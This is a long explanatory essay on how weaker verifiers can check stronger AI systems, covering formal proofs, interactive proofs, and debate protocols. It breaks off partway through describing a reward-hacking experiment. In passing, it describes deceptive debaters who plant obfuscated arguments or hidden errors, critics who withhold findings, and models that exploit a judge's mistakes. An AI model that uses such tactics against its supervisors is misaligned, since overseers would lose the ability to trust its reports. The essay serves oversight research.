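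How hard a statement is to check has little to do with how hard it is to prove. One of OpenAI's papers takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, so a mathematician who knows Lean can check it quickly. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, without any proof, takes over 10,000 lines beyond the library. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of that statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

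Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that never states the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think it proved the conjecture.

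The written argument may also be wrong when the formal proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. In one, an estimate in the written proof needs control of four extra derivatives, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five, so the Lean estimate is weaker.

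The mismatches between the paper and its code don't cast doubt on the theorem, which Lean has checked, but they matter to someone who wants to learn from the paper or reuse one of its steps. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs finish. Like Rice's theorem, this concerns a method that works for every text, so they could still find the mismatches by comparing one paper with its code.

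### Proofs about ordinary software

Rice's theorem allows someone to verify a program that wasn't designed to be verified, if they can find a proof for that particular program. Until recently, such verification was usually too expensive. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

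The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run code on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since even an input of 100 bytes has about 10²⁴¹ possible values. The team automatically turned each test into a formal specification, and Claude proved that no input within a size limit could make the program crash. The proofs total about 180 million lines for the Rocq proof assistant, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

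The guarantee covers only 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It doesn't establish that the libraries are secure, because an application might call a library in a way that no test does, or run on hardware that differs from the model. A program that never crashes can also return the wrong answer every time. Ruling that out requires a specification of the right answer, which few programs have. The zlib compression format has one, and Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation conforms to it.

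Making proofs easy to produce therefore removes only part of the work of verification. Critics used to say that formally stating what a program should do takes about as much work as writing the program. Fuzz tests avoided that work here because everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash.

### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Most of what people want to check about an AI system's work has no formal statement. A supervisor may need to know whether a plan is wise, or whether a research proposal would make later systems safer. Researchers disagree about whether judging such work is generally easier than producing it.

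Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, thinks checking an answer is easier than finding one. His main example is research and development, where he finds checking work much easier than producing it in virtually every field. A reviewer can often recognise a good paper without being able to write one. Jan Leike, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, considers a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding all the bugs in code, but once another model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily judge whether it is real.

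John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that delegating work to AI is much less promising than Christiano supposes, because people often miss faults in what others make. He expects that if he researched almost any ordinary product in his house in depth, he would find it bad in ways he had never noticed. A keyboard, for example, may seem fine in the shop but strain its owner's wrists for years. Buyers can't reward a manufacturer for fixing faults they don't see, so the faults remain.

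Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines sending the plans for an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. Craftsmen could follow the drawings and check every joint, but they would not foresee that cold air would come out, because they don't know how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. They would find out when they switched it on. He worries about plans from a superhuman AI that people could test only by carrying them out, because a bad result might be irreversible.

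Checking an answer is sometimes harder than finding one. It is easy to write a program that finishes, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it will finish. The usual reply is that someone who wants a program that finishes can reject one that is hard to understand and ask for another. This works when some good answers are also easy to check, but nobody has shown that this is true of the most important problems in AI safety.

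Defenders of Christiano's view can also fairly reply that a refrigerator with hidden faults is a counterexample only if designing a better refrigerator is easier than noticing the faults, and for most people it plainly isn't. But a supervisor needs checking to be reliable, and checking can be easier than a very hard task and still be unreliable. Reliability also depends on who supplies the work. If developers train a model to produce whatever its reviewers approve, the flaws most likely to survive are those the reviewers don't notice, so experience checking human colleagues' work may be a poor guide.

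The two sides' best examples also concern different questions. The claim that a program has a bug often has a short certificate, such as an input that makes the program crash, and Leike's second model supplies one. The claim that a program has no bugs usually has no short certificate, and a buyer in Wentworth's position needs this second kind of assurance. If a critic reports nothing, it may have found nothing or may be withholding what it found. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries do certify that a fault is absent, but only because "crash" has an exact definition, and nobody has an equally exact definition of a safe plan.

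## Questioning a single untrusted prover

A prover writes a certificate before the verifier does anything. If the verifier can ask questions instead, the prover must commit to each answer before knowing the next question, which lets the verifier check much more.

Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind woman that one of her socks is red and the other green, though they look identical to her. She shows the friend both socks, puts them behind her back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so after 20 right answers she can be confident that the colours differ, even though she still can't see the difference.

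Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced a general form of this idea in 1985. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier tosses coins, questions the prover and then accepts or rejects a claim. Its work may grow no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length, while the prover has unlimited computing power. The procedure must have two properties:

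- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, the verifier accepts with at most some small probability, whatever the prover does.

The small probability comes from the verifier's coin tosses. Without them, the prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation as a certificate, so the questioning would add nothing.

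### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which dates from around 1990, extends the idea behind the socks trick from one kind of claim to any claim about the total of a polynomial over many inputs. Take g(x, y) = xy + 2x, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 0, 2 and 3, and the prover wants to convince the verifier that they add up to 5. Both work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

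1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open. This gives 2x + 3x, so it sends 5x.
2. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 0 + 5 = 5, which matches the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 40. Since 5 × 40 = 200, which leaves 99, the prover now has to show that g(40, 0) + g(40, 1) = 99.
4. The prover sends g(40, y), which is 40y + 80. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 80 + 120 = 200, which again leaves 99.
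5. The verifier picks a random y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 360, which leaves 57. The verifier works out g(40, 7) directly, also gets 57, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the total is 6. It can't send 5x, because the check in step 2 would fail, so it sends something that passes, such as 6x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these two agree only at x = 0. If the verifier picks 40, the prover has to defend the claim that g(40, 0) + g(40, 1) is 38, when it is really 99. To pass step 4 it must send another false line, such as 80y + 80. At y = 7 that line gives 34, but the verifier calculates 57 and rejects the claim.

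A false claim can survive only if one of the random picks lands where a false line crosses the true one. The chance of this is at most 1/101 in each round, so at most 2/101, or about 2%, overall. The verifier must pick each number only after the prover has sent its line. A prover that knew the verifier would pick 40 could send 28x + 90, which passes step 2 with a total of 6 and agrees with 5x at 40. It could then answer honestly from then on.

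Adding four numbers is easier than all this, but the protocol becomes useful as the number of variables grows. With n variables, each appearing to at most the power d, and a prime p in place of 101, the chance of missing a false total is at most

nd / p.

With 100 variables, each raised to at most the third power, and a 39-digit prime such as 2¹²⁷ − 1, the chance that the verifier accepts a false total is below one in 10³⁵. The total has about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier only reads 100 short polynomials and evaluates g once. Checking a random sample of the terms would almost never catch a single wrong one. Random checks work on polynomials because two different low-degree polynomials differ at almost every point.

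Many questions in logic can be written as totals of this kind. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The total over all inputs is the number of inputs that make the formula true. A prover can therefore show that a very large Sudoku has no solution by showing that its number of solutions is zero, although nobody knows of a short certificate that no solution exists.

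### IP = PSPACE and the power of the prover

Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class that limits memory but not time. Nothing outside PSPACE has an interactive proof with a single prover, because a computer that keeps within the memory limit can work out how well the best possible prover would do. If IP stands for the problems that have interactive proofs, the result is

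IP = PSPACE.

So a verifier can check that the first player in a board game has a forced win within a set number of moves, even though the complete strategy is far too long to read. If strength means computing power, this refutes the claim that a weaker reasoner cannot check a stronger one, assuming that some problems in PSPACE are too hard for the verifier to solve alone. In software engineering, *iSMC* (2026) describes a program that checks designs against their specifications and supports its verdicts with interactive proofs.

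However, the theorem assumes a very powerful prover. In the example with 100 variables, adding up all the terms at a billion billion per second would take about 40,000 years. A prover too slow to do this can't convince the verifier of a true claim, though it still can't fool the verifier into accepting a false one, because soundness doesn't depend on the prover's speed.

In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum devised *doubly-efficient* proofs, in which an honest prover needs only moderate time and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the question. According to *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014), the prover's work in such protocols may exceed the original computation by a logarithmic factor, or by a constant factor in a later version.

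However, they cover fewer problems. The verifier's work grows with the *depth* of the computation, which is the number of steps it would take if everything that could run in parallel did. If a computation has a trillion steps but a depth of only 1,000, the verifier's work depends mainly on the 1,000 and the length of the input. If every step has to wait for the one before, the depth is also a trillion and the verifier saves nothing. Later work covers some of these long computations, if they use little memory.

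### When part of the computation is human judgement

All these protocols need the computation written out in full, because the verifier finishes by evaluating a formula at a random point. But the things people want to check about AI often depend on somebody's opinion. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a model that drafts long legal contracts. The quality of a draft depends on whether a lawyer would approve each passage, and having a lawyer read every draft would cost too much for training.

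Theorists model the lawyer as an oracle, a source of answers that one can query but not inspect. The sum-check protocol fails with this oracle because the verifier would need answers to meaningless questions. A lawyer can say whether clause 12 is fair, but the verifier would also need the lawyer's verdict when the bits describing the clause are 40 and 7 instead of 0 and 1.

A result *relativizes* if it still holds when the prover and the verifier can both consult any oracle. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, which holds that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. This is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't apply to tasks whose answers a program can check. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. A 1994 proof shows that the two classes differ for almost every random oracle, which gives each question a fixed but random answer.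 Two competing provers can restore the result, which is one reason for the interest in debate.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that for any time limit t, there is a t-step computation using a random oracle that a verifier with a single prover cannot check with substantially fewer than t oracle queries of its own. This holds even if the verifier and prover exchange many messages and a dishonest prover is assumed to have limited computing power.

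For example, suppose a computation asks the oracle a million yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. One false answer reverses the result. A verifier that repeats 1,000 randomly chosen questions has only a 0.1% chance of including the one that the prover lied about.

Barbara and colleagues were working on cryptography, and a random oracle is a pessimistic model of a lawyer's judgement. The oracle's answer to one question reveals nothing about its answer to the next, whereas a lawyer who rejects a clause in one contract will probably reject a similar clause in another. The theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle, but a method could still exploit some regularity in human judgement or in how the computation uses that judgement.

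### Computations that tolerate a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues found protocols for two such cases. The first is a computation that is ε-*robust*, meaning its output stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A prover must therefore falsify more than that fraction to change the output, and random spot checks can catch this. If 1% of the answers are false, 1,000 random checks will miss all of them about once in 23,000 attempts, regardless of how many answers the computation uses.

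When the computation fixes all its questions in advance, the protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and keeps a log of every question it put to the oracle and every answer.
2. The prover and verifier run a special interactive proof that the log leads to the claimed output. The verifier needs to see only a few entries, which it chooses at random.
3. The prover sends those entries, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle to see whether the answers are right.
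4. A doubly-efficient proof shows that these are the questions the computation really asks. Otherwise the prover could replace an awkward question with an easy one and report its answer truthfully.

If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must first send a checksum of each stage of the log, so that it can't change the log to suit the verifier's choices. A more efficient version uses cryptography to commit the prover to the whole log at once, but a dishonest prover with enough computing power could break the commitment.

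In the second case, the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier tests whether the two polynomials are consistent at a single random point, which is enough for the same reason as in the sum-check protocol.

These are the verifier's approximate numbers of oracle queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the first two rows, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^(−σ).

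| Computation | Secure against | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, with questions fixed in advance | Any prover | σ/ε |
| Robust, with questions in d dependent stages | Any prover | σd/ε |
| Robust, with either kind of question | Provers with limited computing power | 1/ε |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Provers with limited computing power | 1 |

The single query in the last row is less useful for human supervision than it looks. A standard method can turn any database into a low-degree polynomial, but the verifier then has to query the polynomial at points that correspond to no entry in the database. Nobody knows how to express such a query as a question for a human expert, such as a lawyer.

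Robustness is a more natural assumption. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that depends on a few of their answers isn't worth much. They suggest making a computation robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

That works for a question such as whether most of a contract's clauses are well drafted, as long as the result isn't close, but not for whether *every* clause is acceptable. Suppose the contract has 500 clauses and nine people judge each one, making 4,500 judgements. Changing five of them can reverse the majority on a single clause, and so the verdict on the whole contract. The computation is therefore robust only for ε below 5/4,500, or 1/900, and the verifier needs at least roughly 900 judgements, more than the 500 it would need to ask one person about each clause. A supervisor looking for one hidden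 flaw, such as a back door in a large program, has the same problem.

### Models that prove their own answers

When a program can check the answers, no human has to judge them, but someone still has to supply a prover. An AI model may give the right answer without being able to prove it, so it can't always serve as the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions and prove their answers correct. They wanted a guarantee about each answer, because a model that scores 90% on a test can still get a student's algebra question wrong.

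Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 it is 6, and the proof is a pair of whole numbers, −1 and 3, such that

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. A false answer therefore has no valid proof. This is the simplest kind of interactive proof, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier uses no randomness.

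A small model with 6.3 million parameters gave the right answer 99.8% of the time after ordinary training, but it had not learned to prove its answers. After training on examples of proofs that the verifier accepts, it proved 60.3% of them. Amit and colleagues then let the model generate its own proofs and reinforced the ones that the verifier accepted, which raised the figure to 78.3% but took millions of training steps. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the original examples was more effective and raised it to 96.0%. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their method of reinforcing accepted proofs.

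The model in the last version was right 98.6% of the time, so a user who accepted only proven answers would reject every incorrect answer and a few correct ones. The guarantee against incorrect answers comes entirely from the verifier and would hold for any model, however capable or dishonest. But someone must design a verifier for each task and show that it is sound, and in these experiments each task also needed its own model.

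### A person asking the questions

A human verifier also makes mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses someone who questions a single model, accepts its claim after enough passed checks and rejects it after one failure. Let q be the highest probability that a check, done properly, passes a false claim. If the person does the check properly with probability at least c, the probability that a false claim passes is at most

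1 − c(1 − q).

Multiplying these figures over all the checks gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, even if the model adapts its answers along the way. More checks reduce this chance, but they also make a true claim more likely to be rejected. If the person makes a mistake in 1% of checks and each mistake leads to a rejection, a true claim passes 20 checks only about 82% of the time.

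In one of the paper's examples, an organiser checks a model's claim that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks requirements at random. If there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them, each random check has a 1/200 chance of finding it. Even an organiser who never makes a mistake would need 598 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so it would be quicker to go through the list once.

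Questioning is much more efficient when each check has a good chance of exposing any error. Suppose a model claims that the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B, is C. Freivalds' test multiplies B by a random column of 0s and 1s, multiplies A by the result, and checks whether this equals C times the same random column. If C is wrong anywhere, the test detects it at least half the time. For tables of 1,000 rows and columns, the test takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion to work out AB by the usual method.

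The researchers compared five of these tests with one full multiplication, each done by a person with the same total effort available. They aimed to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. The five tests would accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time, compared with at most 6.2% for the full multiplication, where the person was more likely to make a mistake. The five tests would also accept a true claim at least 91% of the time, and only they met both targets. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is. When the researchers halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it met both targets too.

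The person can also follow up on anything suspicious, as long as random checks continue at a rate fixed in advance. Answers that only clarify the argument don't count as evidence. Needing a value of q that holds whatever the model says is a serious restriction in practice. The schedule has such a value because the organiser can list every requirement, but nobody can list everything that might be wrong with a research plan.

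The researchers also ran simulations with language models as both prover and verifier, using two sets of very hard exam questions. When the researchers told the prover to defend a wrong answer, the verifier rejected it most of the time. In ordinary use, the answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

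## Debate between two strong reasoners before a weak judge

Someone who questions a single model has to think of every check themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving that job to a second model. In their game, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Whatever one system wins the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

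Their example is a choice of where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument, rather than covering everything relevant to the choice, until a debater has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

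### One ending out of a million

A debate about counting shows why a single line of argument can be enough. There are 82,025 prime numbers from 1 to 1,048,576 (2²⁰), but suppose Alice claims there are 82,026.

1. Alice says how many primes are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total.
2. Bob chooses the half whose figure he disputes.
3. They repeat both steps on that half until only one number is left. The judge then checks whether it is prime.

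If Alice's total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, so if Bob knows the true counts, he can trace the error to a single number. If her total is right, she can give true figures throughout, and Bob loses whatever he chooses. The 20 two-way choices lead to 1,048,576 possible endings, and the judge inspects only one. The judge would still inspect only one if there were 100 choices and about 10³⁰ endings.

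Board games work in a similar way. To settle whether the first player can force a win within a set number of moves, the debaters play the game, and the judge needs to know only the rules. If both debaters play perfectly, the first player wins within that limit exactly when a forced win exists. One such game is therefore enough to settle the question, even though the answer depends on the whole tree of possible games.

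Irving and colleagues rely on the standard result that one can turn any PSPACE question into a game with a moderate number of moves and a final position that is quick to check. If both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can therefore decide any PSPACE question. The same judge could decide only questions in P when working alone, and could decide only those in NP with a single statement from one debater.

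Questioning a single prover also covers PSPACE, but debate still works when the judge has to consult an oracle, such as a lawyer, because a debate ends in an ordinary question that the lawyer can answer. Idealised amplification also reaches PSPACE, because every problem in the class can be solved by splitting questions to a moderate depth. In amplification, however, a person has to think of the right smaller questions. Irving and colleagues argue that debate can work even when no human could do that, because the opponent finds the weak point in the argument.

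Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge can decide everything that efficient debate can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. In their setup, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob names one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it. For a computation with 2²⁰ elementary steps, the pointer takes 20 bits and the result and inputs take 3, for a total of 23. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits.

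Bits are a crude measure of human effort, since an expert may need a day to settle one yes-or-no question. The theorem also assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it does not cover the case where one is much more capable than the other.

### Testing the premises

The PSPACE result depends on four assumptions: the debaters are equally able, they play optimally, defending a lie is harder than refuting one, and the judge gets the last step right.

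Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies he cannot refute. Developers can easily make the two equally able by using the same network for both, but Bob may still be unable to refute her. In the counting debate, Alice can make up a total, while Bob has to know the true number of primes in each half to refute it.

No practical system plays optimally, and small errors add up. If Bob picks the false half 99% of the time, he makes 20 choices in a row without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Training may also fail to converge. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

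"AI safety via debate" calls the third assumption its central claim and says that only experiments can test it in a given setting. An informal test used photographs of cats and dogs. Two players who could see the photograph argued before a judge who couldn't, and each could reveal one pixel. If one player, Alice, says that a small green patch is the cat's eye, the other, Bob, may reply that it is grass. Alice can then ask why there is no green just above or below it. The honest player usually won, but the players knew the truth, and a pixel could settle any dispute about the picture.

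The last assumption must hold for every one of the million possible endings, because a dishonest debater can choose where to put the error. Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime, when it is 7 × 13. Alice can add one to the true count of primes for every range that contains 91 and give correct figures for all the others. Bob can trace the error only to 91, where the judge sides with Alice.

A debater could exploit the mistakes people make when judging arguments. Irving and colleagues discuss one of these, belief bias, which is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They suggest training judges, avoiding questions on which people judge badly, or using several judges, though a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

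### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people on physics questions and found a way of arguing that defeats the third assumption. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor, and neither debater can find one.

Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which. If he guesses, Alice splits the range again. Halving it down to a single candidate would take more than a thousand correct guesses, so Bob has practically no chance of reaching a factor. A long false argument whose flaw neither side can find is called an *obfuscated argument*.

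Alice can make the same complaint about Bob. If he proves that the quick test is reliable, she can reply that his proof has a flaw she can't find. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's contains an error but can't point to it. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, and so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this trick, because finding an error in a short proof should be much easier than factoring a huge number. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. As far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every question they had been studying. The debater picks a relevant statement that is probably true if the answer is right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the statement, uses it to support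 the answer, and then repeats the process with another statement. If the answer is wrong and the statements are independent, ten of them will all be true only about one time in a thousand. Otherwise, the debater has at least one false premise, and usually several, from which to defend the wrong answer.

They conclude that debate is trustworthy only for arguments small enough that a random search would find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Much expert knowledge does not rest on either kind of argument. An expert may be rightly confident because of long experience, yet unable to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

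### Writing the whole argument out

One repair, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make Alice write down her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob then points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An obfuscated argument fails because Bob can go through every step himself. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than carrying out the argument once, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The method also works with an oracle, since the judge asks the oracle at most one ordinary question.

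Human judges disagree, so in a further version, Alice predicts how they would vote. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because of a clear flaw. She predicts that three quarters of human raters would see the flaw. If Bob disputes this, raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

The number of judgements depends on K, which limits how much small changes in the raters' probabilities can change the chance of a final "yes". The number grows in proportion to K², but it doesn't grow with the length of the argument if K stays fixed. The constant factor is so large that, by the protocol's formula, one disputed step needs about 20 million judgements even when K is 1. A practical version would have to use far fewer.

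Doubly-efficient debate also covers fewer questions than the original game, which covers all of PSPACE. It works when a person could in principle check the answer by reading a complete argument of moderate length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion essay, explains that this limit may matter because a model that has learned good rules of thumb from a huge amount of text might solve a problem in a few steps, while a solution using only steps a human can check could be too long to write down. Alice could give the short version and expand only the steps that Bob disputes. But then Bob has to know which step to dispute, and obfuscation becomes possible again.

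### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which dates from 2025, keeps the short arguments but no longer requires Bob to locate an error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a version that corrects a mistake in the original theorem. It works roughly like this:

1. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
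2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how likely each combination is.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. She splits that subclaim, and Bob estimates the new parts. If his new estimates imply a different probability for the subclaim, Alice gains points for having predicted the direction of the change and loses points for having predicted the opposite.
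5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose that Alice's claim requires ten subclaims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can consistently give each subclaim a 90% chance and the whole claim no chance. If Alice says that 90% is too low for one subclaim, she gains 0.1 point nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" is no better, so Bob is protected even though he hasn't found the false subclaim.

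However, a dishonest Bob can give the same odds when all ten subclaims are true. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but off by only ten percentage points on each subclaim. An honest Alice can reliably beat him only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε, however the changes are coordinated.

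An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. If the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A mathematical proof is usually unstable, since one false lemma can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and reserve debate for claims that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence.

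Stability also affects how many debates training requires. If debates go d levels deep, developers need roughly ρᵈ of them to get a useful signal. At six levels, that is 64 debates if ρ is 2 and a million if ρ is 10, which is no better than choosing at random among ten subclaims at each level.

An honest Bob doesn't need Alice's argument to be stable, so the method rejects some true arguments but does not reward false ones. There are three important limits, however:

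- Bob's computation may have to exceed Alice's by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims that is about a billion, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.
- The guarantee is about average rewards over many questions. The judge may still be wrong about a particular one.
- The proof shows that Bob has a good way of choosing probabilities, but it finds that way by using the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one too.

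### When a critic helps the judge

The 2018 paper included one experiment, with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar each stated which digit they would argue for, then chose three pixels each. The honest debater won for 88.9% of the images. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the figure fell to 74.4%.

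Those debaters had an advantage in information because only they could see the image. Many early tests with language models gave debaters the same kind of advantage by hiding a text from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Khan and others (2024) found gains with hidden text, whereas Kenton and others (2024) found weak effects or none when the judge could see everything and was only a less capable model. A likely reason is that quoting a hidden text gives the judge new evidence, but when the judge already has the text, the debaters have to help it reason.

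Elasky and colleagues studied the harder case. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The last column shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score |
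|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The gap in solving ability doesn't predict the benefit of debate. Debate helped in the first row, where the gap was 8.5 points, but not in the second, where it was 13.2. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The size of the gain also depends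 on the prompt. A simpler one halved the gain for the largest Qwen model, to 7.3 points.

When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, because the critic gave them something concrete to check, such as an input that makes the program fail. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the points. According to Elasky and colleagues, the Engels study compared debate with three other oversight games, including one about finding back doors in code. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but success fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

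That is compatible with the table. A more capable critic may be more useful to the judge, so debate can help more when the gap is wide. The judge can still be wrong more often than it would be with a weaker opponent, because the questions and the deceptive arguments are also harder.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

Developers would use debate mainly to train models, and a model in training can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes to get a high score without doing the task well. This is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents it. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

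In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and its reward was the share of eight judgements in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

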